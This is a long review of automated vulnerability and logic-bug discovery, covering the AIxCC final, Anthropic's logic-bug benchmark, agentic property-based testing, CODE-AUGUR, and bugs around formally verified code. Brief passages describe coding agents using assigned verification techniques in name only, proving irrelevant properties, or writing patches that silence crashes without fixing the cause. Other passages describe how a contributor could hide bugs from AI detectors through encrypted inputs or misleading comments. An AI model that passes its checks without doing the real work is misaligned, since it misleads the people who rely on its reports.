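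Other teams built much simpler systems. FuzzingBrain, the predecessor of FuzzingBrain V2, ran 23 search and repair strategies as separate Python scripts, and a language model had written over 90% of its code. BugBuster, from the academic team 42-b3yond-6ug, found bugs with fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used language models only for supporting tasks such as generating seeds.

| System | Main approach to finding bugs | Vulnerabilities found | Spending on models | Spending on computing |
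|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Many fuzzers, symbolic execution and model agents | 43 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| BugBuster | Fuzzing, with models supplying seeds | 41 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| RoboDuck | Model agents organized around suspected bugs | 34 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | Fuzzing, with cheaper models for selected tasks | 28 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| FuzzingBrain | Fuzzing and many simple model strategies | 28 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
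| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | The widest range of techniques, in 53 components | 28 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzing, with several models | 1 | $700 | $7,100 |

The counts and spending figures come from Kim and colleagues. The spending covers repairs as well as searches, and the counts may include a few bugs that were already in the projects, since those also earned points.

BugBuster found almost as many vulnerabilities as Atlantis while spending about one twenty-seventh as much on models. It finished only sixth because it lost most of its points for patches to a fault in its submission software. Its result suggests that a system doesn't need elaborate model agents to do well on bugs of this kind, though the seeds its models produced may have been essential.

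Reliability affected the final ranking more than search technique did. Atlantis scored 392.8 points and Buttercup 219.4. Buttercup and RoboDuck had been competitive until partway through, when both largely stopped scoring, probably because the compiled files from a Wireshark challenge filled about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Atlantis itself failed on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, and those challenges contained seven planted bugs.

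### What everyone missed

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it. Atlantis found at most 43, so the other six systems added at least 11. Up to seven of those could be the POI bugs, which Atlantis missed because its detector crashed. Running several systems therefore protects against a crash in one system's detector as well as against gaps in what it can detect.

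If the seven systems had missed bugs independently, the chance of a bug escaping all of them would be the product of their miss rates, which ranged from 20/63 for Atlantis to 62/63 for Lacrosse. That product is 0.0086, so about half a bug out of 63 would be expected to escape, but nine did. Some of the finds in the table may have been real bugs and not planted ones, which would make the true miss rates higher. But even if that applied to five finds by each team (and to Lacrosse's only one), the expected number of bugs missed by everyone would be only about 1.5 if the misses were independent.

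Zhang and colleagues chart the results for each vulnerability but do not total those that only one team found. They describe a clear example of one in dav1d, a video decoder, where the planted bug made a calculation exceed the largest number its variable could hold. AddressSanitizer, which detects illegal memory accesses, does not report this kind of overflow, and only Buttercup successfully used the sanitizer that does. Without that sanitizer, the other teams could have run their fuzzers for much longer and still missed the bug.

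Zhang and colleagues also ran a conventional fuzzing set-up on the planted bugs, with several fuzzers working in parallel and sharing their inputs. They repeated the experiment three times and counted a bug if any run found it. This set-up found 34 of the 63. The teams' systems found 22 that it missed. Combined with DARPA's total of 54, these figures imply the following split:

| | Conventional fuzzing found | Conventional fuzzing missed |
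|---|---|---|
| At least one team found | 32 | 22 |
| No team found | 2 | 7 |

If the misses had been independent, the bottom-right cell would contain about four bugs. It contains more, which is unsurprising because all seven systems included fuzzers. A longer run or a different fuzzer might also have moved some bugs to the left-hand column.

Of the 22 extra finds, 14 were in Java, so conventional fuzzing found at most 9 of the 23 Java bugs. It found at least 25 of the 40 C bugs. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the improvement, and FuzzingBrain is their best evidence. It used only model-led methods apart from parallel fuzzing, and it found several bugs that the conventional set-up missed. But nobody tested the systems without their models, so the size of the models' contribution is uncertain.

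Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that supplied a set of code changes, compared with fewer than half of all the planted bugs, so knowing where to look evidently helped. But the changes with planted bugs were all fairly short, at 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without planted bugs ran from 3,200 lines to more than a million. The final therefore gives little evidence about whether these systems would find a bug that someone had hidden in a very large change.

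Many misses had little to do with how difficult the bug was. One fault in systemd, which manages services on Linux, crashed the program only on the second run of an input. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran it once, saw no crash and discarded a correct answer. Five planted overflows in shadowsocks, a network proxy, were on different lines of one large function. Some systems grouped crashes by function, so they treated the five bugs as one.

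Four of the bugs planted in PDFBox were not triggered by any team. One of the library's harnesses led to six bugs that made the program hang or run out of memory, and the easiest one to trigger kept stopping the search before it reached the others. This affects any detector that runs the program through that harness, so adding another fuzzer would probably not help unless someone first fixed the easy bug. A detector that only reads the code would not have this problem.

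### Two simple bugs behind encryption

All seven systems and the conventional fuzzers also missed two bugs in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In both, the program tried to use a null pointer, an address that refers to no object. To reach one, an input had to remain valid after a series of bit-shifting operations. The other required data encrypted with AES and then encoded in Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Zhang and colleagues say the models tended to make mistakes in these calculations, and recommend checking them with tools.

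Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, looked at the planted bugs. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), he describes three null-pointer faults, each in the code for an invented network protocol, and calls one "rather crude". The organizers' list also has three null-pointer faults in curl, so two of the three he describes are almost certainly the ones that no team triggered. He thought all the curl bugs were straightforward and that many modern tools could now find them.

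Both assessments can be right. A person or model reading the code may spot the null pointer immediately, but a system that has to demonstrate the crash must also work out the encrypted input. The competition's records therefore do not show whether any of the models noticed these two bugs. If the bugs went unreported only because the systems could not build the inputs, the rule that kept out false positives also excluded some correct findings.

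Someone concealing a bug could use the same obstacle. Code that decrypts its input before doing something dangerous would resist every detector that needs a working demonstration, and many programs have legitimate reasons to decrypt data. A detector that flags suspicious code for further review would not be stopped, but reviewers would have more false alarms to check. Stenberg mentions that one commercial tool, ZeroPath, had recently reported over 600 potential issues in curl.

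### More computing or another method

Team Atlanta measured how much extra computing helps a fuzzer by testing Jazzer, the standard fuzzer for Java, on a separate set of 54 vulnerabilities. Jazzer exploited 8 of them when run on 3 processor cores for 12 hours, and still only 8 when run on 50 cores for 24 hours, about 33 times as much computing.

Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk had described the general pattern in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020). They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in about half the time. But finding linearly more new bugs in the same amount of time takes exponentially more machines. In their example, each additional bug might require twice as many machines.

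Suppose one bug is triggered by one in a million random inputs, a second by one in two million, a third by one in four million, and so on. A fuzzer that has just found one must roughly double its total inputs to find the next. At that rate, a 33-fold increase in computing should find about five more bugs. Jazzer's total did not rise, which suggests that the 46 remaining vulnerabilities were far harder for it than the 8 it had found. They may have needed structured inputs or exact values that random changes almost never produce.

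As with the repeated passes in the previous section, a different method can add more than further runs of the same one. The AIxCC systems found planted bugs that conventional fuzzing missed, including some that needed particular file formats, text patterns or compressed data to trigger them. The systems used models from mid-2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and Zhang and colleagues note that newer models had become much better at finding bugs by early 2026.

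Static analysers also miss many bugs. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Andrew Habib and Michael Pradel ran three of them (Error Prone, Infer and SpotBugs) on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. The tools found 8, 5 and 18 bugs respectively. Together they found 27 different bugs, or 4.5%. Most of the missed bugs depended on what a particular program was meant to do and matched no general pattern of error.

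The three tools seldom found the same bug, so Habib and Pradel described them as mostly complementary. But the tools found so few bugs that there was little chance of overlap. Independent tools would have had less than one find in common on average, whereas these had about four, judging from the totals. They overlapped more in what they missed, since all three failed to report the same 567 bugs.

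A later study, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022), found higher recall in a test of six analysers on 192 real vulnerabilities in C programs. The analysers missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining analysers lowered that range to between 30% and 69%, but raised the share of functions flagged as suspicious by 15 percentage points. The two studies used different languages and kinds of bug, so they do not show that analysers improved between 2018 and 2022.

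### What a crash can settle

The rule requiring a failing input gave AIxCC a fairly reliable oracle that took little effort to run. It covered more than memory errors, as the planted bugs belonged to 34 categories, including some that let an attacker read files outside a permitted folder or run system commands. Java programs do not normally crash when this happens, but Jazzer has sanitizers that raise an alarm when they recognize certain operations that someone decided in advance to forbid.

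A logic bug like the shop program's half-price sale would have earned nothing. The real bugs that the teams found were also all faults that made the program fail visibly, such as memory errors, numerical overflows and exhausted memory. Zhang and colleagues count 25 of them in ten projects, up from the 18 in DARPA's first announcement.

This oracle also has a weakness when it is used to check repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted bugs to two agents, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and a repair agent from Atlantis, and asked them to write patches. Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers judged 20 of them to be wrong. They judged 26 of the Atlantis agent's 57 such patches to be wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. One changed the colours at the edges of an image, which no test had covered.

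The organizers also sent the teams 13 bug reports in the style of a static analyser, 8 of which were correct, and asked them to judge each one. Atlantis, Buttercup and FuzzingBrain called a report correct when it matched a failure they had already triggered. They had no comparable evidence for calling a report false, since failing to trigger a bug does not prove that it is absent. BugBuster and Artiphishell relied mainly on a model's judgement and answered 10 and 9 of the 13 correctly, compared with the 8 that a system would have scored by calling every report correct.

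## Four search methods on 21 logic bugs: Anthropic's test of 2026

The AI Cyber Challenge gave no points for bugs that leave a program running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports a test of four search methods on logic bugs. The company's security research group, the Frontier Red Team, tried the methods first without telling the model which rule a bug broke and then after telling it.

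Logic bugs may be very common. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks ran a system called NOVA on 3,915 open-source projects and counted 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 8% belonged to the types that fuzzers have long handled. The other 92% includes logic bugs but also code injection and access to files outside a permitted folder. Java fuzzers already have alarms for some bugs of both these kinds, so the share that depends on a project's own rules must be smaller than 92%. The company named none of the projects, so outsiders can't check its figures.

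### The benchmark and its grader

Anthropic's test used 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026, according to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026). Nine came from the database engine SQLite, eight from the PNG image library image-png, and four from compression libraries (three from zstd and one from Brotli).

The model received the unpatched source code and had to submit an input that exposed the bug. The grader ran each input on the unpatched and patched versions, and counted the bug as rediscovered if the return value or the output differed. Suppose the shop's owner had patched the pricing function by capping the total discount at 50%. For a price of 1000 with a 60% coupon, the unpatched version returns 400 and the patched version returns 500, so that input would count. A 40% coupon would not count, because both versions return 600.

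This is the comparison oracle again, with a second version in which the bug is known to be fixed. It works for grading old bugs, but someone looking for a new bug has no patched version to compare with.

Anthropic ran each method three times on each bug and counted the bug as rediscovered if at least one run found it. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The grader scored them after the run ended, so the model couldn't use the results as hints. The model had to infer the rule from the source code in the blind trials, while the researchers told it the rule in the informed trials.

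### Four ways to look for one bug

The half-price bug can illustrate how these four kinds of method work. Suppose code in another file stops the shop from printing a price tag below half the list price, which gives an attentive reader a clue to the owner's rule.

In agentic code review, the model reads the code, guesses at a rule and looks for places that break it. For example, it might notice that the pricing function lacks the limit that is checked on price tags, and try a 60% coupon. If the program returns 400, the agent has found an input that breaks the rule.

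In an informal correctness proof, the model instead tries to argue, step by step, that the function always obeys the rule. For the result to stay at or above half price, the member discount and the coupon must add up to no more than 50%. Gold members already get 25%, so their coupons must not exceed 25%. The model looks for a line that guarantees this and finds none. The failed step supplies a test case in which a gold member with a 26% coupon pays 490 instead of at least 500. Having to cover every case may lead the model to examine code that a reviewer would skim. But the argument is ordinary prose that no program checks, unlike the machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). A mistaken step could make faulty code look correct.

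In model-assisted fuzzing, the model can write the harness, choose the seeds and turn the rule into an assertion. The fuzzer then generates inputs. The assertion matters most here because a half-price sale doesn't crash the program.

Model-driven symbolic execution also needs the rule in a form a program can check. The model selects a piece of code and writes the condition that counts as a violation, and the engine searches for a price, tier and coupon that satisfy that condition. This is easy for the shop function but much harder for a database engine, which has far more paths.

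### What the rule was worth

Anthropic ran all four methods with Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

Once the model knew the rule, review and proofs found nearly all the bugs. The model could evidently construct failing inputs for these bugs, which suggests that the main obstacle in the blind trials was not knowing what the code was supposed to do.

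Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, even with only 21 bugs. With the rule supplied, proofs found 13 more bugs and lost none. If the rule made no difference and each change were equally likely to go either way, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 4,096 trials. But 17 of the 21 bugs came from two projects, so the size of the gap could be quite different in other projects.

The difference between review and proofs in the blind results is much weaker evidence. Even if the two methods disagreed on only three bugs, all in favour of review, a split that uneven would arise by chance a quarter of the time. The totals also don't show how many bugs both methods found. Together they could have found from 11 to 19 bugs, and only the higher figure would be a strong reason to run both.

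The model may also have learned from the rule where to look. For instance, a rule about how an index must match its table points to the code that maintains indexes. AIxCC's systems benefited when the organizers narrowed the search to a set of changes. The gap therefore probably reflects both knowing the rule and knowing where to look. A trial that named the relevant function but withheld the rule would separate the two.

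The grader could give too much or too little credit. It checked the model's output but not its reasoning, and Anthropic assumed that a successful input reflected a correct understanding of the rule. With 1,000 submissions, a model could sometimes succeed by luck. In the repaired shop, about half of all coupons from 0 to 100% would expose the bug for a non-member, so a random batch would almost certainly include one. Such luck would mostly raise the blind scores, since a model that knew the rule would rarely need it. That would mean the rule helped more than the table suggests. But a model that understood a bug and couldn't build the right input got no credit, which was also a weakness of AIxCC's scoring.

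Counting the best of three runs makes every method look more reliable than a single run would be. Review's blind score of 11 means that between 11 and 33 of its 63 runs succeeded, so a single run had a 17% to 52% chance of finding its bug.

The choice of projects probably also helped the model, because their rules are easier to guess than those of most business programs. A compressed file should decompress to the original, for example, and a published standard defines a valid PNG image.

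### Why the tools added so little

Supplying the rule raised fuzzing's score only from 0 to 1. In the symbolic-execution trial, the model identified 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two. So most of the difficulty for these methods lay in something other than inferring the rule, perhaps in writing suitable harnesses and assertions, or in code too complex for the engine.

The model also found fewer bugs by reading in that trial (13) than in the review trial (20), although it had the same rules in both. Operating the engine may have taken effort away from reading the code.

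A rival explanation is that models use these tools badly. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write a version of zstd in Rust, with instructions to use one of many techniques, including fuzzing, property-based testing and several kinds of formal verification. He ran each instruction 80 times at each of two effort settings and measured how often the result passed every hidden test. Agents given no extra instruction did well above average. Those told to use a technique tended to adopt it in name only. With formal methods, they mostly proved irrelevant properties. In one test of a feature that handles four data streams, they supplied four identical streams, which would hide any bug that swapped one stream for another.

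Luu's agents were writing software, not looking for bugs in it, and they used a different model from Anthropic's. Still, his results make it risky to treat the zeros as a limit of fuzzing or symbolic execution. The zeros measure what one model achieved with those tools, and an expert might have done better with them.

### Newer models, old bugs and new ones

Anthropic repeated the blind code review with nine models. Pogorelec reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models were evidently better at working out unstated rules, locating the relevant code, or both. Mythos 5.2 still missed six bugs, whereas the slightly older Mythos 5 missed only one when it had the rules.

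The bugs were already public, so the researchers checked for memorized answers by asking each model about all 21 without showing it the source code. This check can't fully rule out memorization, because a model that can't describe a bug without the code may still recognize it when it sees the code. Memorization is a bigger problem for comparing models than for comparing blind and informed trials, because Mythos 5 had the same memory in both conditions.

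In a separate search, the researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, Caliptra (an open-source security component for computer chips), the Linux eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler. The eBPF verifier inspects small programs before the Linux kernel runs them and rejects any that might be unsafe. The Rust compiler rejects programs that break the language's safety rules. A logic bug can make either one accept a program it should reject, without the checker crashing. These discoveries are stronger evidence against memorized answers than the benchmark results are, but they don't measure recall.

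### Rules inferred from what code usually does

Dawson Engler and colleagues were inferring unwritten rules from code long before language models could read it. Their paper *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001) treats code as evidence of what its programmers believed. A line that dereferences a pointer implies that the programmer believed the pointer wasn't null. If a nearby line then checks whether the same pointer is null, the two beliefs conflict, and something is wrong whichever belief is correct.

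Other beliefs are only probable. If a program calls one function to acquire a lock and another to release it, the pairing might be a coincidence. If 999 of 1,000 acquisitions have a matching release, the pairing is almost certainly a rule and the exception is probably a bug. Engler and colleagues ranked suspected violations with a statistic of the same kind that Knight and Leveson used:

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

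where n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number that follow it and p₀ is an assumed baseline rate. With a baseline of 0.9, following the rule in 999 of 1,000 places gives a z of about 10.4, and following it in 9 of 10 gives zero. The lone exception in the first group therefore goes near the top of the list. The method found hundreds of bugs in systems such as Linux and OpenBSD.

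The method needs many similar pieces of code to compare. If 40 pricing functions cap their discounts and one doesn't, the odd one out is easy to spot. If the shop has only one pricing function, there is no majority to learn from. If most of the functions have the same mistake, the method will treat the mistake as the rule and flag the correct functions.

Tools such as Daikon needed records of many runs to infer a program's invariants. Bieber, Pei and Yin (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Program Invariants?*, trained models to predict invariants from source code alone. Current models also draw on function names, comments, documentation and general knowledge, so they can propose a rule that applies in only one place. Because no count of examples supports such a rule, it is more important to check it another way.

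### Turning a guessed rule into a test

A property-based test states something that should hold for every valid input, and a testing library generates inputs that might break it. For a Python version of the shop function, a test of the half-price rule could look like this:

```
@given(integers(0, 100000), integers(0, 2), integers(0, 75))
def test_never_below_half_price(price, tier, coupon):
    assert 2 * final_price(price, tier, coupon) >= price
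```

The first line gives the ranges for the price, tier and coupon, and the last line states the rule. The Hypothesis library generates inputs within those ranges and checks the rule against them. Most programmers write few such tests because good properties are hard to think of.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave that job to an agent built on Claude Code and running Claude Opus 4.1. The agent first works out whether its target is a function, a file or a larger module. It reads the source and documentation and checks how other code calls the target. It then proposes properties, such as that decoding an encoded value returns the original, and writes and runs tests for them.

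If a test fails, the agent considers whether the code or the test is at fault, and it may rewrite the test and try again. If a test passes, the agent checks that the test was meaningful. In one run, it noticed that it had wrapped an entire test in code that caught every error, including the failure it was looking for. It removed the wrapper, and the test exposed a bug. When the agent is convinced that a bug is real, it writes a report with a short program that reproduces it.

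The researchers ran it on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 reports for a total of $5,474. Two of the researchers judged 50 of the reports and, after discussing their disagreements, decided that 56% described valid bugs and 32% were also worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of valid bugs is wide, from 42% to 70%.

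The two reviewers often disagreed at first. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because every report included a failing test, much of the dispute must have been about whether the tested property was a real requirement. Anthropic's memory-safety reports to Firefox were much harder to dispute, because AddressSanitizer had confirmed each one.

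The 56% may also be too high for the reports as a whole. The paper describes the 50 as a random sample from the 80% of reports that Opus 4.1 ranked highest. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues instead write in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that they "manually selected" them, in which case the percentage may not generalize at all. Even a random sample would have left out the lowest-ranked fifth. If none of those reports were valid, the overall share would be about 45% and the cost per valid bug about $12, rather than the paper's $9.93. Counting only reports with the top score raised the valid share considerably, to 18 of 21.

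One of the bugs was in NumPy, the main numerical library for Python. Its `wald` function draws random numbers from a distribution that has no negative values, but the function sometimes returned negative numbers. The agent knew this property of the distribution from mathematics and wrote a simple test for it. But the agent's proposed fix was wrong. The researchers traced the bug to a calculation that lost precision when it subtracted nearly equal numbers, and NumPy accepted their fix.

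These finds are not directly comparable with fuzzing's poor scores on Anthropic's benchmark, although property-based testing is closely related to fuzzing. The Python agent could report any bug in 933 modules, whereas the benchmark required finding one particular bug. Maaz and colleagues did not measure recall, so their agent may have missed most of the bugs in the packages it tested.

### Assertions for a fuzzer to attack

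The Python agent can miss a bug because it tests only the rules it thinks are worth testing. An agent can also miss a bug by reading the code and wrongly deciding that it is safe. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks those decisions. Whenever its agent judges code secure, the agent must write the assumption behind that judgement into the source as an assertion. A fuzzer then tries to make the assertion fail.

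Anthropic explains the idea with an AIxCC bug in Little CMS, a library that converts colours. The library stores the number of colour channels in a pixel both in the pixel's format and in its colour space, and the two numbers must agree. A function appears to enforce this by comparing the colour models of the format and the colour space. An agent that reads it could reasonably conclude that the numbers always match.

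The function makes an exception for the wildcard `PT_ANY`, which matches any colour model. An attacker can use it to create a format with 13 channels for a colour space with only one. Nothing goes wrong immediately, because the library only stores two integers. Later, in a different file, the library loops through 13 channels of a pixel that occupies four bytes and reads past the end.

A conventional fuzzer has to get through both stages before AddressSanitizer reports anything. With an assertion that the two counts are equal, the fuzzer only has to reach the first stage. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* explains that the system also guides the fuzzer by rewarding inputs that come closer to breaking the assertion.

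When an assertion fails, the agent has to decide whether the program has a bug or the assumption was wrong. If the assumption was wrong, the agent revises the assertion and the fuzzer tests it again.

Luo and colleagues chose a fuzzer because another language model would tend to miss the same cases as the first. This is an argument for diversity as Littlewood and Miller model it, since a fuzzer doesn't need to understand the code and can hit the wildcard that a reader forgot. But the two methods are not independent, because apart from its usual search for crashes, the fuzzer tests only assumptions that the agent has written down.

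CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than Claude Code and AIxCC's winner, Atlantis, on two benchmarks, one drawn from AIxCC and the other from a public vulnerability database. The range is wide because it covers different benchmarks, models and competing systems. CODE-AUGUR also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 16 of which developers have confirmed or fixed.

Anthropic's informed trials also gave a fuzzer correct rules, yet the fuzzer found only one bug. Part of the difference from CODE-AUGUR's results may be that many of the bugs CODE-AUGUR targets eventually cause a crash, as the Little CMS bug does. For those bugs, an assertion helps the fuzzer reach a failure that an ordinary oracle can confirm. For a pure logic bug, only the assertion can detect the failure, and only if it encodes the right rule.

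### When the inferred rule is wrong

A rule that is too strict causes false alarms. The Python agent looked at `LookupDict`, a class in the web connection library requests, and inferred from its name and parent class that it should behave like Python's standard dictionary. It doesn't, and a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never meant to. The agent also reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the function was using the older Julian calendar, but admitted that it was confusing. Maaz and colleagues concluded that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can say which property is correct.

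Models can disagree about the same question. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes a suspected flaw in a popular JavaScript package. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 rated it critical and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated it high, but GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour, not a bug. A majority vote would have counted it as a flaw without showing what the package's developers had intended.

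A rule that is too weak does more damage, because a fuzzer can expose a mistaken rule only when the code violates it. For example, an agent might read the shop function and conclude only that a price must never be negative. The half-price sale obeys that rule, so the fuzzer would not flag it.

Revising rules can also weaken them. After the fuzzer makes the channel counts differ in Little CMS, an agent might decide that the wildcard was meant to allow the mismatch and loosen the assertion. The bug would remain, and the fuzzer could find it only by reaching the later memory error.

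Someone who wants to conceal a bug could encourage such mistakes. The Python agent is instructed to test only claims found in the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it, and a malicious contributor can write some of those claims. A comment describing the shop's secret coupon as a staff benefit might make a price of zero look intentional. Engler's approach is harder to mislead if dozens of other functions follow the rule, because the contributor would have to change most of them, but it doesn't help with a rule that applies only once.

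Assertions left in the source code give some protection against later changes. CODE-AUGUR keeps its assertions in a project after the search ends, and Luo and colleagues report that these assertions helped identify an incomplete repair in gpsd, a program that handles data from satellite-navigation receivers. If a contributor's change violates an assertion, a fuzzer may expose the violation. The contributor could delete or loosen the assertion first, but that edit would appear in the changes submitted for review.

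## Bugs in and around proved code: a compression library and a blockchain client

Formal verification can check an assertion for every input, not just those a fuzzer tries. Programmers state a property of some code in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), and then prove it in steps small enough for a program called the kernel to check.

A proof establishes only the stated property, and only for the code as modelled in the proof assistant. It also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the result to hold but isn't checked by the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) include the specification, the verifier, the compiler, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware in this base.

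As with the shop's missing half-price rule, an omission from the specification can let a proof succeed, even on useless code. Suppose someone specifies a sorting function by requiring only that its output be in ascending order. This Lean function qualifies:

```
def badSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
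```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof. The specification doesn't require the output to have the same elements as the input. If that requirement were added but meant only that every value in one list also appears in the other, a function could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification should therefore require each value to occur equally often in both lists.

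### A proved library on an unproved runtime

Many programs use the compression library zlib. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, reports that his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Claude set the size limit only because it needed some bound to complete the proof, and it chose one that was large enough.

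Senjak (2018) had already proved the same kind of property for a compressor written in Coq, so the new part was that an agent did the work. The property is also weaker than it may seem, because a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem covers only compressed data that the library itself produced, not the malformed files an attacker would send.

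The researcher Kiran Gopinathan tested the library, called lean-zip, with another Claude agent. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, Gopinathan describes first removing the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code was proved. The agent ran 16 fuzzers with sanitizers for about 19 hours, used static analysers, and wrote 48 test files based on past zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two bugs outside the proofs.

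Both involve lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. This code reads a size from the file's header and requests that much memory without checking it against the file's real size. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and stop.

A claimed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes has a worse effect. Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program as it runs, adds 24 bytes for its own records:

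24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23.

A 64-bit number can't hold this total, so it wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves about 23 bytes but lets the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space. Every version of Lean 4 released until then had this buffer overflow. The compression theorem couldn't have exposed it, because the proof treats an array as a mathematical sequence that takes up no memory.

The clean result for the library's own code may owe more to Lean than to the theorems. Lean manages memory automatically, which prevents many overflows even in unproved code. The archive code, for example, had no theorems, and its bug caused a crash, not memory corruption. The theorem also rules out wrong output, which the sanitizers don't detect. Fuzzing an unproved decompressor written in Lean would show how much the proofs contributed to memory safety.

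### The same test on proved and unproved compilers

A study of C compilers gives a better comparison because it used the same test on proved and unproved software. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

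Csmith also found bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Six were in the unproved front end and made CompCert silently produce wrong code. In one, CompCert compared −1 with 1 incorrectly because it treated them as unsigned numbers, which can't be negative. Two other bugs came from an error in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction takes a signed 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, but the model omitted this limit. CompCert used −44,432, and the assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, rejected it.

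Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimizing stages, even after about six years of processor time. It found such bugs in every other compiler it tested, so a weak test is unlikely to explain the result. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of that code.

Yang and colleagues also never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a test program, whereas Knight and Leveson found shared failures. Yang's team suggests that most compiler bugs occur while the compiler is working on its internal version of the program, and that these versions differ greatly between compilers.

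### Sixteen bugs around three proved systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs, none in the proved communication protocols. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk. In Verdi, for example, a client could hide extra commands inside a request. Another Verdi bug was in a function generated from proved code. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

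Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs. The other two bugs were in specifications. In Chapar, an assertion repeated the condition checked just before it, so it could never fail.

The interface code and specifications were usually only a few hundred lines, so the researchers had little material to test further. They built a toolkit that focuses on these parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its shim layer. Three research prototypes can't establish how common each kind of bug is, but the pattern matches the results for lean-zip and CompCert.

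### A proof that fools two checkers

The kernel that checks a proof can also have bugs. De Moura wrote in February 2026 that, unlike a test suite, "A proof cannot be gamed." On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after the report. A kernel that accepts a contradiction will accept a proof of anything, including that `badSort` keeps every element.

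Users can run a second checker as a precaution. Lean (2026) reports that nanoda, a separate checker, didn't have this bug. But nanoda had recently had an unrelated bug, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Checkers with different bugs can protect well against accidental errors, because a faulty proof is unlikely to trigger both by chance, but an attacker can put both exploits in the same proof.

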